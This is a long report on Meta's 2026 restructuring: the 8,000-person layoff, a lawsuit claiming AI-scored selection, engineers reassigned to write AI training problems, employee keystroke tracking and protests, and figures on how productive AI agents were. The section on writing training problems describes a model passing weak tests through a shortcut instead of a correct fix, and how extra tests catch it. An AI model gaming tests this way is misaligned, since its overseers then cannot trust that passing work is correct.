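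The executive's projection suggests that the deepest cuts could not have been limited to a few teams. To dismiss a quarter of its staff through 60% cuts, Meta would have had to cut teams that held about 42% of its employees. That share would have been higher if the cuts were shallower or if some people moved to other jobs. This fits the account of Reuters' sources, who remembered "many teams", slightly better than Meta's account, which referred to "certain teams", although the projection and the 60% scenarios may have come from separate exercises.

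### Meta's reply

Meta described Project OT to Reuters as a year-long effort to cut costs, redesign teams and move staff into priority areas, such as producing training data for its AI models. It said that during the restructuring it had asked some teams to carry out "a scenario planning exercise" on the possible effect of "redeployments, open role closures and cuts".

Meta acknowledged that the most drastic scenarios involved cutting some teams by up to 60%. It declined to name the teams, but said that several major units were not part of the exercise. According to Politis, it also said that the scenarios had always included the option of reassigning people instead of laying them off, and that it had never intended to cut 60% of its entire workforce. Meta said the result was "moving thousands of employees to do priority work on several newly-established teams", and that it had not gone ahead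 with every scenario, "and it was never assumed we would".

The events of May support part of this. Meta moved almost as many people as it dismissed, so redeployment was a real option, but one that only the company could choose. In describing the result, Meta mentioned the thousands of people it had moved but not the 8,000 it had dismissed.

The phrase "scenario planning" fits some parts of Project OT better than others. Companies often consider options they never carry out, and the 60% reductions may well have been among them. The two waves were more definite, since Meta confirmed them and the first took place in the month planned. November seems to have been in between, with a date but no number of job losses.

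### The night of 19 May

On the night of 19 May, Zuckerberg met senior executives and halted planning for the second wave of layoffs, due in November. The first wave went ahead the next morning, when Meta told 8,000 people that they had lost their jobs. Outlook Business writes that Meta abandoned Project OT, but only the second wave is known to have stopped. The transfers into AI work continued, and units were still using pods in June.

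Reuters could not establish why Zuckerberg changed his mind. It reported that by then employees were in open revolt over a transformation they believed was partly meant to replace them, internal data suggested that agents were not raising productivity as hoped, and some investors were asking what Meta had gained from its AI spending.

Other outlets presented these circumstances as causes. Politis writes in its introduction that employee backlash and disappointing AI results "led" Zuckerberg to drop the second wave. The Next Web attributes the decision to the technology in its opening, but later acknowledges that Reuters could not find the reason. InternetUA attributes it to both the revolt and the technology. Reuters' own subheading says the plan unravelled "after employees rebel and the technology disappoints", which gives only the order of events.

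Some evidence supports each explanation. The protests came before the decision, and Zuckerberg afterwards told the remaining staff that they needed more stability. But the protests had not stopped the May layoff, and he could have said this even if he had cancelled the plan for another reason.

Infrastructure teams had warned of reliability problems in March and April. The best-known productivity figures come from a June post by Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, several weeks after the decision. Zuckerberg may have seen similar numbers earlier, but nobody has reported that he did.

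Investors' doubts are harder to connect to the decision. Shareholders who worry about AI spending might lose faith in a plan that relies on agents, but they might equally want Meta to cut more jobs to save money. Executives may also have wanted to see how teams coped with the first wave before planning another.

If Meta stopped the November wave because the agents fell short, it could revive the plan when they improve. If the revolt stopped it, employees have more influence over the company than most of them probably think, at least while rivals are eager to hire them. Reuters could not determine what further restructuring Meta is planning, and Engadget's *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan* says Zuckerberg may only have paused the second wave.

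## How the May 2026 layoff was announced and how people were chosen

Meta's staff did not know in the spring of 2026 that executives were planning two rounds of layoffs. They found out about the May layoff in stages, from a press report in March, a company memo in April and then the layoff notices.

### From the March report to the morning of the notices

In March Reuters reported that Meta was considering cuts of 20% or more, which would have meant nearly 16,000 people. Meta called the report speculative. The May layoff was half as large as the 20% Reuters reported, though that figure was not far below the human-resources executive's projection of about a quarter or more for the whole of Project OT.

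Meta also gave managers talking points about how roles would "evolve". The word sounds more like a transfer than a dismissal, and an employee who heard it from a manager could not tell which to expect.

In April Meta confirmed that it would lay off about 10% of its staff on 20 May and close about 6,000 open roles. Its stated aims were to make the company more efficient and to offset its other investments, according to an internal memo described in CBS News' *26 Meta workers sue over alleged AI-aided layoffs*. People who expect to lose a job at a large company can often look for an opening on another team, so closing these roles made things worse for anyone at risk.

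Staff now knew the date and size of the layoff but not who would lose their jobs, and they waited at least twenty days to find out. Adel Wu, a former employee quoted by the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi (2026), described a "doomsday" mood during earlier layoffs, when people took home free snacks, drinks and phone chargers. Her account is better evidence of what long-serving staff remembered than of what happened in May. In a 2026 post on Blind, quoted in Barrientos's *Meta Workers Rage Against AI-Driven Layoffs on Anonymous Blind Forum*, one user called the company "dead and depressing".

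Meta sent the notices in waves by region. According to NDTV's *She Was Sleeping Less Than 4 Hours*, some employees in Singapore received theirs as early as 4 am local time (1 pm the previous day in California), with Europe and the United States to follow. If those notices went out early on 20 May, the first people had already lost their jobs when Zuckerberg called off the November wave.

NDTV expected engineering and product teams to be hit particularly hard, which fits Gergely's report that some teams lost 30–40% of their people. Cuts that deep in some teams imply very small cuts elsewhere. For example, if a fifth of Meta's staff worked in teams that lost 35%, the other teams would have lost less than 4% on average.

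### Severance, notice and work visas

Barrientos says the severance terms were 16 weeks of base pay plus two weeks for each year of service. He doesn't give a source, and the terms probably apply only in the United States, since other countries have their own rules on dismissal. Someone with five years at Meta and a base salary of $200,000 would receive 26 weeks' pay, or $100,000. Payroll taxes, benefits and better-paid staff could explain why Meta's average severance cost was higher, at nearly $150,000, so the terms are plausible.

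Some of the people who later sued were due to leave from 22 July, nine weeks after they received their notices in May. US law generally requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, which probably explains the gap.

Employees on work visas face a second deadline. Once their jobs end, they have up to 60 days to find another employer willing to sponsor them, change their immigration status or leave the country, according to *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*, a summary of the case by the law firm Manatt. They can't work in the meantime. If the 60 days run from a last day of 22 July, they end on 20 September. That gives visa holders four months from the May notices to find a new sponsor, in a year when technology companies were cutting more jobs than any other industry. Severance provides income during the search but doesn't extend the deadline.

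### Two accounts of how Meta chose people

Linh Doan, a director in Meta's human-resources department, gave the company's account in a July declaration to a federal court. She stated that business leaders had chosen whom to lay off using seven documented criteria: job level, past performance ratings, tenure, location, job function, specialised skills and the efficiency of the reporting structure. *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* (Sellers, 2026) reports that she also denied that AI had made any selection decision.

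Several of these criteria have little to do with how well a person works. A leader who wants fewer sites or layers of management can dismiss an excellent engineer because of where the engineer works or who their manager is. Doan did not list Meta's tool for identifying "Irreplaceable Talent" among the criteria.

Reports that Meta dismissed strong performers are therefore compatible with its account. The best known is an anonymous Blind post, quoted by NDTV, about a woman who was a mid-level engineer. According to her teammate, she had a good record and no performance warnings, and for several months had slept less than four hours most nights to meet a deadline. The teammate had seen her submit code at 3 am and again at 6 am. The teammate admitted to being an average performer but kept their own job. Another user replied that the cuts were random.

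Teammates see a colleague's code but may not see the formal rating, and they can't see what a director was told to save. The cuts may therefore have looked random from inside the team even if someone above it applied criteria consistently. They may also have been close to random in practice, since two leaders who weigh tenure and location differently can draw up quite different lists from the same seven criteria.

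Twenty-six dismissed employees gave the court a very different account. They alleged that Meta had not relied on "the considered judgment of managers who knew the work", in the words of their complaint, quoted in Ars Technica's *Lawsuit claims Meta's layoff decisions were made by AI, not humans* (2026). They alleged that Meta had used several internal systems to score and rank staff:

- Metamate, Meta's AI assistant;
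- "second brain" agents, which employees had trained on their own messages and documents;
- productivity scores based on keystrokes, mouse activity, screen content, browser history and email;
- dashboards that counted how many tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, each employee used;
- AI-assisted performance reviews.

The dashboards also sorted employees by how far they had adopted AI, with labels such as "AI Native", "AI First" and "AI Enabled".

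Meta's main public answer was that people, not AI, made the decisions. That could be true even if much of what the employees allege is also true, because a director may choose every name personally while looking at ratings that already reflect an AI score. According to Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication that carried a Reuters report, the employees say their performance reviews depended partly on how much they had adopted AI. Past ratings are on Doan's list, so AI use could have affected the selection through them.

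Wiessner, in *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you, proving it is*, an analysis for Reuters, reports that Meta also denied considering AI usage when identifying people for dismissal or reviewing performance. The two sides therefore disagree about what went into the ratings and what information the leaders had when they chose whom to dismiss. Meta's records could settle both questions.

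### The lawsuit

The 26 employees filed their suit on 13 July 2026 in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, where Judge William Orrick took the case. It appears to be the first against a major US company over the alleged use of AI in layoffs. The plaintiffs are anonymous and live in six states and Washington, D.C. They include engineers, managers, researchers and designers, according to CXM's *Judge Won't Block Meta AI Layoffs, But Leaves Door Open*.

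Half of the plaintiffs had taken leave connected with children or care. Eight women and four men had taken maternity, pregnancy-related or parental leave, and one woman had cared for a relative and later taken bereavement leave. Others had taken medical leave. The Decoder reports that, according to the complaint, one plaintiff received her notice two days before giving birth.

Accounts differ on what the 26 plaintiffs have in common. Ortutay and Olson (2026), in *26 Meta employees accuse Mark Zuckerberg of using AI*, write that each had taken protected leave and had also requested or received a disability accommodation. The law firm Carlton Fields writes in *Lawsuit Challenges Meta's Use of Artificial Intelligence to Make Layoff Decisions* that each had taken or requested leave, faced interference when trying to take it, or sought an accommodation in the two years before the layoff.

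One man's allegations fit the looser description better. He had a serious health condition, and Meta's provider had approved his leave. He alleges that a manager discouraged him from taking it and warned that he would be picked for the layoff if he did. If a manager did say this, a person was treating leave as a reason for dismissal, and it would matter little whether software was doing so too.

The plaintiffs are pursuing their 21 legal claims in arbitration, a private process in which an arbitrator rules instead of a judge or jury. Like many US employees, they had signed agreements to settle disputes with their employer this way, and they had already started arbitration when they sued. The agreements contain a narrow exception that lets either side ask a court to block something irreversible in the meantime, and the plaintiffs used it to ask for an order keeping them employed. They also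 wanted Meta to audit its selection process and preserve the data, according to the broadcaster Audacy. They are seeking remedies that include reinstatement, back pay and lost shares, according to a Guardian report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

### What US law protects

The Family and Medical Leave Act (FMLA), the main federal law on leave, gives eligible employees up to 12 weeks of unpaid leave a year for a new child, a serious illness or the care of a close relative, and protects their jobs while they are away. Carlton Fields explains that an employer may not treat such leave as a "negative factor" in any employment decision, including a layoff.

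The protection gives an employee on leave no greater right to a job than if she had stayed at work, so a company may lay her off if she would have lost her job anyway. If she challenges the dismissal, the company has to show that she would have lost it even if she had not taken leave.

Suppose a team of ten includes a woman who has just taken 12 weeks of maternity leave. If Meta closes the whole team, she loses her job lawfully along with the other nine. Suppose Meta instead dismisses the two people who produced the least code over the past six months. She was at work for 14 of those 26 weeks, so if she worked as fast as her colleagues, she would have produced 54% as much code as they did and come last. If Meta counted code per week worked, she would be level with them.

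The plaintiffs say that Meta counted in the first way. The law firm Holland & Hart describes their theory as being that someone who takes twelve weeks of leave inevitably produces less than a colleague who worked straight through. In the complaint, quoted by Ortutay and Olson, the plaintiffs say that "by design" employees on leave cannot accumulate many of the scores. The same problem would arise with a spreadsheet, but AI makes it harder to notice because a manager who sees a single productivity score may not know that it includes twelve weeks of zeros.

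The plaintiffs' second argument is based on disparate impact, the principle that a rule that looks neutral can still be discriminatory if it falls more heavily on a protected group and the job does not require it. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal ban on employment discrimination, covers sex but not leave as such. The plaintiffs' lawyers therefore argue that women take more pregnancy and caregiving leave, so a system that records absence as poor performance hurts women more than men. This argument does little to help the four fathers, who have to rely on the laws that protect leave directly.

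The Trump administration has told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, and the agency that enforces employment-discrimination law has dropped some of them. Workers can still bring such claims themselves. In California, new regulations forbid automated decision systems that have a disparate impact by sex or disability.

### The judge's rulings

Orrick refused on 17 July to stop the dismissals. He was deciding only whether the plaintiffs needed emergency protection, which depended on how strong their case was, whether waiting would do them irreparable harm, how the hardship to each side compared, and what served the public interest.

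The judge found that the case raised "serious questions", but not that the plaintiffs were likely to win. He wrote that they "were not in the rooms where it happened", so they could not rebut Meta's statement that people had made the choices, though he did not find that the statement was true. According to Black's Law.com article *Wave of the Future* (2026), the judge wrote that the exchange of evidence during arbitration would be needed to test the credibility of Meta's witnesses. He ruled against the plaintiffs, but their lawyers gave the order a generous reading, presenting it as confirmation that "the core of this case is moving forward".

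The plaintiffs had more trouble showing irreparable harm. They named five kinds, and Orrick held that an arbitrator could later remedy four of them, including lost health insurance and unvested shares, with money or similar relief. Courts usually treat a loss as reparable if money can be awarded for it, though compensation a year or two later may be a poor substitute for health insurance lost late in a pregnancy.

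The fifth was immigration status. Four plaintiffs held Meta-sponsored visas. At a hearing on 16 July, Orrick indicated that he would look more closely at these four, according to Law360's *Meta Staffers Fight Uphill To Block Allegedly AI-Targeted Cuts*. The next day he wrote that the threat of removal from the country was "likely" irreparable harm, and ordered Meta to explain by 23 July how and why it had selected them.

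By a hearing on 24 August he had grown more doubtful, and he said the plaintiffs were unlikely to get a preliminary injunction, the longer-lasting order that would have preserved their jobs during arbitration. Miller (2026), in *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*, reports that the evidence so far had not persuaded him that they would probably succeed, and that he thought arbitration was the better place for their claims and their request for an independent audit.

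### Data that would test the claim

Twenty-six cases cannot establish a pattern in a layoff of 8,000. Many employees take leave in any two-year period, and some would lose their jobs even if the company ignored leave when choosing whom to lay off. The table uses invented numbers for a company of 80,000 people, 4,000 of whom have recently taken leave.

| | Took leave | Did not take leave | Total |
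|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 4,000 | 76,000 | 80,000 |
| Dismissed if leave makes no difference | 400 (10%) | 7,600 (10%) | 8,000 |
| Dismissed if people who took leave fare worse | 600 (15%) | 7,400 (9.7%) | 8,000 |

In both cases, hundreds of people who had taken leave lose their jobs, easily enough to produce 26 plaintiffs. But in the second, people who had taken leave are about one and a half times as likely to be dismissed as everyone else. Calculating the real ratio would require knowing how many of Meta's US employees had taken protected leave and how many of those it dismissed.

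Even that ratio could mislead if parents were concentrated in the product teams that Meta cut most. They would then lose their jobs more often even if nobody counted leave against them. A fairer comparison is between people at the same level, in the same kind of job and in the same unit. Meta would probably also want to compare people with the same performance rating, but if taking leave lowered people's ratings, that comparison could hide the bias the plaintiffs allege.

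An auditor would therefore need to examine how Meta produced the ratings and scores. The auditor could compare each person's scores before, during and after leave to see whether weeks away were counted as weeks of no work. The auditor could also check drafts of the dismissal lists and records of which dashboards each leader opened. If the leaders never saw the AI scores, and the scores never fed into the ratings, the plaintiffs' main theory fails, whatever the ratio turns out to be. The man whose manager allegedly warned him against taking leave would still have a case.

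An earlier lawsuit against Meta began with much better figures. Nicolas Franchet, a former senior director, claims that the February 2025 dismissals of supposed low performers discriminated by age. The HR Digest quotes his suit as alleging that employees aged 40 and over were 1.5 times as likely to lose their jobs as those under 40, and those aged 50 and over 2.5 times as likely. *Is Meta Targeting Older Workers?* (Sharma, 2026) reports that he took the figures from data Meta had given to dismissed staff. US law requires companies to provide such data when they ask a group of dismissed workers to give up age-discrimination claims, but it doesn't require them to disclose who had been on leave.

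When the plaintiffs' lawyers asked current and former employees to come forward, they acknowledged that Meta holds "virtually all the relevant information" on the claims about leave. An arbitrator can order the company to produce some of it, but the proceedings are confidential. Christine Webber, an employment lawyer not involved in the case, told Reuters that a worker who proved in arbitration that a system discriminated would have "no way of sharing that information with other employees".

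## Staff moved to AI training work and tracked at their computers

Meta was also using the employees who kept their jobs in May to train its AI, and many employees concluded that they were training their replacements. That spring the company moved thousands of people into AI work, many of them engineers who now wrote exercises for its models. It also installed software on US employees' computers to record how they worked.

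### The "Draft"

Meta set up Applied AI Engineering in March 2026 to support the researchers who build its models. Maher Saba, a former vice-president of Reality Labs, ran it and reported to Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer. The unit had around 2,000 people on the day of the layoff, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Meta begins laying off 8,000 employees amid A.I. transformation* (2026), a New York Times article. By mid-June it had about 6,500, according to The Next Web's *'It's literally the gulag'*.

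Meta forced many of them to transfer. In *Why is Meta destroying its engineering organization?*, Gergely Orosz (2026) dates these transfers to late April, when executives ordered product teams to give up a large share of their engineers. On 18 May, two days before the layoff, staff learned that Meta was moving 7,000 people to new AI work. The company told managers to present Applied AI as "a high priority initiative, directly from Mark", and said taking part was not optional.

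Some employees learned of their move to AI training work from a surprise email, according to the TechCrunch article *Meta's months-old AI unit is a soul-crushing gulag*. One of them wrote on Reddit that the process seemed "quite random". Employees began to call it the "Draft" and themselves "draftees". Draftees who objected to the move could resign.

Meta's engineers were not used to being assigned work. For most of the company's history, new engineers spent six weeks in a "bootcamp", tried small pieces of work with teams that had openings, and picked one. They could also change teams easily later. Orosz says that choosing a team through bootcamp had been dying out since about 2024, but most engineers with a few years at Meta had once chosen their own work.

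Meta said that people who joined Applied AI would be safe from the May layoff, so for a few weeks some of the least popular jobs at the company were also among the safest. Draftees had less quantitative job insecurity but more qualitative insecurity, because they had lost work they had chosen and perhaps some of their career prospects. Orosz noticed that nobody was changing their LinkedIn title to "data labeling at Meta".

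### How many engineers other teams lost

The published figures for the transfers differ widely, partly because they measure different things.

| Figure | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 7,000 | Everyone moved to new AI work | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| About 6,500 | People in Applied AI in June | The Next Web |
| 4,000–5,000 | Software engineers among those 6,500 | Orosz, June |
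| 30–50% | Engineers whom core teams lost to AI training work | Orosz, June |
| 20–30% | Engineers whom infrastructure and product teams lost to AI training work | Gergely Orosz, later in the summer |
| Up to 30% | Fall in headcount in some engineering units by the end of May, from transfers and layoffs together | Reuters, in TechSpot |

According to Tronco, all 7,000 transferred employees went to Applied AI, but Meta has said that the transfers went to several new teams, so the unit's headcount probably differs from the number of transfers.

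Orosz estimates that Meta has about 25,000 engineers. If 4,000 to 5,000 of them were in Applied AI, that was 16–20% of the total. Core teams could easily have lost a larger share if other parts of the company lost few people.

The percentages are harder to reconcile. Orosz lowered his range over the summer without explaining why, and even the lower range is above what Reuters found, since Reuters' 30% is a maximum that includes layoffs. Group size may explain some of the gap. For example, if a unit of 100 engineers has ten teams of ten, and two teams lose five people each while the other eight lose two each, the unit loses 26% of its engineers but the two worst-hit teams lose half of theirs. Orosz had talked to several engineers from teams like those two.

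Orosz heard that Applied AI had taken some teams' best engineers, including people who knew things about a system that nobody else did. He reports that Instagram's Trust and Safety team, which protects accounts from abuse, lost about half its staff to transfers and layoffs.

### Writing problems for an AI model

Some of the work was simple data labelling, such as judging whether a web page looked good. More often, according to Orosz, an engineer invented a programming task, wrote tests to check the result, and packaged everything in a container, a sealed copy of a program with everything it needs to run. Several AI models then attempted the task, and the engineer read their code and gave feedback.

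Here is an invented example. A calendar program has a bug: a weekly meeting set for 2 pm in London jumps to 3 pm when British clocks go forward at the end of March. The engineer supplies the faulty program and asks the model to fix it. A tempting shortcut is to move every weekly meeting an hour earlier from the day the clocks change in the United States, which in 2026 was three weeks before they changed in Britain. The engineer writes three tests:

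| Test | Faulty program | Shortcut | Correct fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| The London meeting is at 2 pm in April | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| The London meeting is at 2 pm on 18 March | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| A weekly 2 pm meeting in Singapore, where clocks never change, stays at 2 pm | Passes | Fails | Passes |

The model tries the problem many times, and training makes it more likely to write code like the attempts that passed. If the first test were the only one, training would reward the shortcut as much as the correct fix. Thinking of the other two tests requires knowing how calendar software fails, which is why Meta wanted experienced engineers for the job.

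The problem also has to be hard enough. If a model solves it on every attempt, the scores are all the same and training on them doesn't improve the model. The State of AI, a website about the industry, argues that the best models now need new problems written by people, because data generated by AI no longer improves them much. If so, Meta could not simply have a model write the problems instead of its staff.

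Mann's *Internal Docs Show Meta Putting Limits on Claude and Codex, Fearing Distillation* also describes guidelines that restricted how the unit's engineers used rival companies' tools, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Distillation means training one model on the output of another. Meta told teams in one memo to pause some tasks in case the tools' output got into its training data.

Using engineers for this work was expensive. If an engineer costs Meta $400,000 a year and works 2,000 hours, each hour costs $200. Orosz says outside suppliers offer developers upwards of $100 an hour for similar work, although the suppliers would add their own margin. He traces Meta's approach to Alexandr Wang, its AI chief, who joined in 2025 when Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of his training-data company, Scale AI. In a 2024 interview quoted by Platformer, Wang said that for many of the abilities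 he wanted in AI models "the biggest blocker is actually a lack of data".

Meta says data from the unit helped train a model it released in July. This is plausible, but the contribution could have been large or very small. To measure it, Meta would have to train the same model without the engineers' problems and compare the two, and it has published no such comparison.

The engineers mostly complained about repetition. One told Wired that the unit was "literally the gulag", where you "barely interact with anyone" and have a set of tasks every week. Most of those who spoke to Orosz found it hard to stay motivated. But one enjoyed the work, kept it interesting by using different technologies, and expected more ordinary software engineering after the training phase.

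### Recording how people use a computer

In April Meta also announced the Model Capability Initiative, or MCI. The software recorded mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes on US employees' work computers, and took occasional snapshots of their screens. It covered certain applications, including Gmail. Meta had first launched it inside its AI unit, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026).

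An internal announcement said that AI models were good at coding but still struggled with things like drop-down menus and keyboard shortcuts. Models learn little about these from written text. A help page for an expense form might tell the reader to choose a currency without mentioning the need to move the pointer to the menu, click, type "eu", check that the euro is highlighted and press Enter.

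A recording can supply those steps by pairing what was on the screen with what the person did next. A model trained on many such pairs learns to predict the next action. An agent similarly receives a goal and a picture of the screen, chooses a click or a keystroke, and repeats the process with the new screen.

However, the recordings did not include the person's goal, so a person or a program had to work out afterwards that a series of clicks was an expense claim. With only occasional snapshots, it would often be unclear what the person had clicked on. People also open the wrong menu or stop halfway through a task to answer a message, and a model that copied everything would repeat those mistakes and interruptions.

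Applied AI was to use this data to build AI tools, four employees told the New York Times, so the two programmes were connected.

### Meta's promises, and who could refuse

Meta promised that it would not use the recordings in performance reviews or for any purpose other than training models, and said it had safeguards for "sensitive content". The 26 dismissed employees who sued in July allege that Meta scored people partly on keystrokes and screen content. Meta broke its promise if any such scores came from MCI, but nobody has shown publicly that they did.

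At first, US employees could not refuse the tracking. When one asked about opting out, Bosworth replied, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop", according to screenshots obtained by Platformer. Others asked what would happen to health or financial information in their email. He answered that Gmail was an approved application and that "it may be best not to check personal email on your work computer". When someone asked what kind of privacy review the project had been through, he wrote, "the usual kind?"

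Employees worried about passwords, credit card details and immigration documents. Not checking personal email would have solved only part of the problem, because people on company-sponsored visas may well have to handle immigration papers at work.

Meta did not install the software in Europe. Platformer attributes this to European privacy law and worker protections, and Orosz heard that data protection was also the reason in the UK. But the software recorded some written exchanges between staff in Europe and their American colleagues, according to The Straits Times.

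### Protests

A petition to end the tracking had more than 1,000 signatures by the day of the layoff. Employees put up flyers for it on office walls. Less than three weeks before the layoff, Mack Ward, a software engineer, wrote an internal post under his own name urging colleagues to sign. "AI is a freight train," he wrote, "but the future is not a foregone conclusion." More than 2,000 people liked the post.

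The petition eventually passed 1,800 signatures, equivalent to less than 3% of the remaining staff. The share must have been higher among US employees, the only ones Meta tracked. Staff at one office called the company the "Employee Data Extraction Factory".

Bosworth was more sympathetic in a question-and-answer session the week before the layoff than he had been in April. He said a great many employees felt anxious about their futures, and added, "It's all bad. I'm not going to try to sugarcoat that."

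In June someone interrupted a livestreamed presentation open to thousands of employees with an outburst about "being the company's bitch", then asked the presenters to pass on an insult to a particular AI executive. Wired heard a recording and linked the incident to growing frustration in Applied AI. Three employees separately told Wired that dissatisfaction was widespread in the unit of 6,500 people. The outburst alone would be weak evidence of that.

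Some senior executives seemed to agree with them. Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer, spoke to Instagram staff that week about "the insanity of this company". He compared their year to running a marathon in a hailstorm during which "your teammate gets replaced and then we're recording you". Bosworth wrote in a memo that Meta had done an "atrocious job" of explaining the vision for Applied AI to the people it had moved there, though this was not an apology for the transfers themselves.

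Zuckerberg defended the tracking at an internal meeting, saying that "AI models learn by watching really smart people do things". In a June memo he admitted that the wider changes had "caused distress" and that Meta had made mistakes.

### What Meta changed

Meta made its first concession on 2 June, when Stephane Kasriel, a vice-president in its AI model-building division, announced that employees could pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption. *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026) reports that the petition had more than 1,500 signatures by then. Hale (2026) doubted in *'We have heard your concerns'* that Meta would grant every request for permanent exclusion.

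A half-hour pause helps someone who remembers to use it before entering card details, but it doesn't address the fear of replacement, because the software records the rest of the day. The protesters demanded that Meta "scrap MCI entirely, immediately, forever".

On 22 June Meta suspended the programme. Washenko (2026), in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*, reported that an engineer had discovered that the programme let the whole company see sensitive data, including private conversations and performance data. Meta said it was pausing the programme while it investigated, and that it had "no indication at this time" that any employee had improperly accessed the data.

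The protests probably made the decision to suspend easier, but they had won only limited changes in two months, and the stated reason was the leak. The leak also confirmed part of what the protesters had said, because Meta had promised safeguards and then failed to keep the data private within the company.

In September Meta said MCI was suspended, not cancelled, and indicated that it would be optional if it returned. The company has not explained how it used the data. Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026), published in late October, found conflicting accounts of whether the recordings had been used to train any model.

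Meta kept Applied AI but began letting engineers opt out in late June, and some returned to their former teams. There is no public figure for how many did. Some engineers' old jobs may no longer have existed, because their former teams had also lost people in the layoff.

Meta also moved to limit the number of people reporting to each manager, which had approached 50 in Applied AI, and by September it was bringing back some managers there. These changes make the unit more like an ordinary engineering division and don't suggest that Meta planned to close it.

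### Were employees training their replacements?

The claim can only apply to jobs lost after 20 May. No one laid off that day had been replaced by a model trained on this data, because Meta had announced the tracking only in April and the model that Applied AI helped to train did not come out until July.

The employees' claim has good support as an account of what Meta intended. Bosworth's memo had already described a future in which agents did most of the work. The TechCrunch article cites an April announcement that Meta's models still lacked the knowledge to outperform people at technical tasks such as coding. Meta had justified the tracking differently, saying that AI models already excelled at coding. Gergely Orosz thinks the later revelations about Project OT proved the employees right.

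Meta publicly explained that it wanted agents to "help people complete everyday tasks using computers". This does not really contradict the employees, because an agent that can file expense claims for customers could also do so for Meta.

The data could automate only part of a job. Coding problems paired with tests teach a model to do work that a test can check, such as fixing a known bug or updating old code. They teach it much less about deciding which bug matters, whether a feature is worth building, or what to do when two teams want opposite things. They also would not replace the knowledge a team lost when its best engineer left, unless someone wrote that knowledge into the problems.

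The recordings were better suited to routine office work, such as filling in forms, booking rooms and copying figures between programs. Recruiters, finance staff and administrators probably do more of this work than engineers, so they had more to fear from the tracking than from the coding problems. Most of the public complaints about being drafted, however, came from engineers.

Refusing to take part would not have protected anyone's job for long. Other AI companies buy or build the same kind of coding problems, and Orosz repeats industry rumours that OpenAI and Anthropic spend more on them than on the training run. Meta's engineers already had access to those companies' coding tools. Even if Meta's own model had never improved, the company could have used a rival's agents and employed fewer people.

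Agents can also lead to layoffs even if they can't do all of any one person's job. Suppose agents take over 40% of the work of each of ten engineers, and checking the agents' output takes a quarter of the time saved. Each engineer then has 30% of the week free, so seven engineers can do the work of ten. Meta could keep all ten and build more, or dismiss three. The training data doesn't determine which Meta would choose, but in Project OT its executives had been planning for smaller teams.

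## Whether the AI agents did the work

Meta could run on much smaller teams only if AI agents let each remaining person get much more done. Meta had relevant figures by June 2026, and Reuters published them in August in *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI*. Engineers were changing far more code than a year before, but the number of features reaching users had grown much less, and more was going wrong. Meta declined to comment on the figures.

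### Meta's internal figures

TechSpot repeats all four figures. In the table, each count starts at 100 a year earlier.

| | A year earlier | 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure | 100 | 320 | 220% |
| New or upgraded features that reached users | 100 | 136 | 36% |
| Major technical and security incidents | 100 | 140 | 40% |
| Staff time spent on incidents | 100 | 170 | 70% |

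The figure for code changes comes from Bosworth's June post, according to The Next Web. Major incidents include service disruptions and possible data leaks.

The ratios between rows seem to contradict each other. Features per code change fell by about 57% (136 ÷ 320 = 0.425), which looks like a large drop in productivity, but incidents per code change also fell, by 56% (140 ÷ 320 = 0.44), which looks like a large improvement in safety. Staff time per incident rose by about 21% (170 ÷ 140 = 1.21).

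The first two ratios mostly reflect the enormous rise in code changes, which are a poor measure of work. Many changes to internal platforms have nothing to do with new features. An engineer might make a database cheaper to run or replace outdated code, and agents are well suited to such chores. If Meta had put off thousands of them and agents finally did them, the number of code changes would rise sharply while the number of new features barely increased, and the company would still be better off.

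Code changes also differ in size. Suppose an engineer used to submit 300 lines of code as one change, and an agent submits the same 300 lines as five changes of 60. The number of code changes rises 400%, while the number of features stays the same. If the code causes one incident either way, incidents per change fall 80% even though the software is the same.

Meta's staff also had reasons to push the count up. SightsIn Plus reported in March that the company had set a goal for 55% of code changes in its central product teams to be "agent-assisted" by the end of 2025. Some engineers working on AI infrastructure had a target of up to 80%.

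Orosz writes that managers were also going to consider each engineer's token use in performance reviews, though Wiessner reported that Meta denied considering AI usage in them. An internal leaderboard ranked employees by token use, and some ran AI tools just to raise their numbers, a practice known as "tokenmaxxing". Employees used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days, which would have cost $900 million at Anthropic's list prices. Orosz thinks Meta probably got a discount but could still have paid more than $100 million.

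Even $100 million a month is $1.2 billion a year, more than a third of the $3.2 billion that Meta saves by laying off 8,000 people, if each cost $400,000. In the July earnings call (Meta, 2026), finance chief Susan Li named other companies' AI tokens as one of the main reasons that expenses had risen 55% in a year. By September Meta was easing off on tokenmaxxing, according to ClawBeat's *Meta Pushes Its New AI Agent on Employees* (2026), a summary of a Wired article.

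### How small a team a 36% rise allows

The count of features is a better guide, because users at least get something from each one. Its 36% rise is big for one year at a company whose headcount had fallen by 1%, though it is small next to 220% and most reports treat it as a disappointment.

Whether it was enough depends on how many people Meta wanted to do without. If a team loses a tenth of its people, the rest must each produce 11% more to keep its output the same (1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.11). The required increase grows quickly with deeper cuts.

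| Share of people who leave | Extra output needed from each who stays |
|---|---|
| 10% (the May layoff, on average) | 11% |
| 19% (the layoff and the transfers together) | 23% |
| 35% (roughly what some teams lost in May) | 54% |
| 60% (the deepest Project OT scenario) | 150% |

A 36% rise in output per person would make up for losing about 26% of the staff. That is close to the cut of a quarter or more that a human-resources executive had projected for the whole of Project OT, so the plan was not absurd as an average across the company. But a 36% rise was far too small to make up for the losses on a team that was cut by 60%. Gergely reports that teams cut by 30–40% struggled to cope with their workload, as one would expect from the table.

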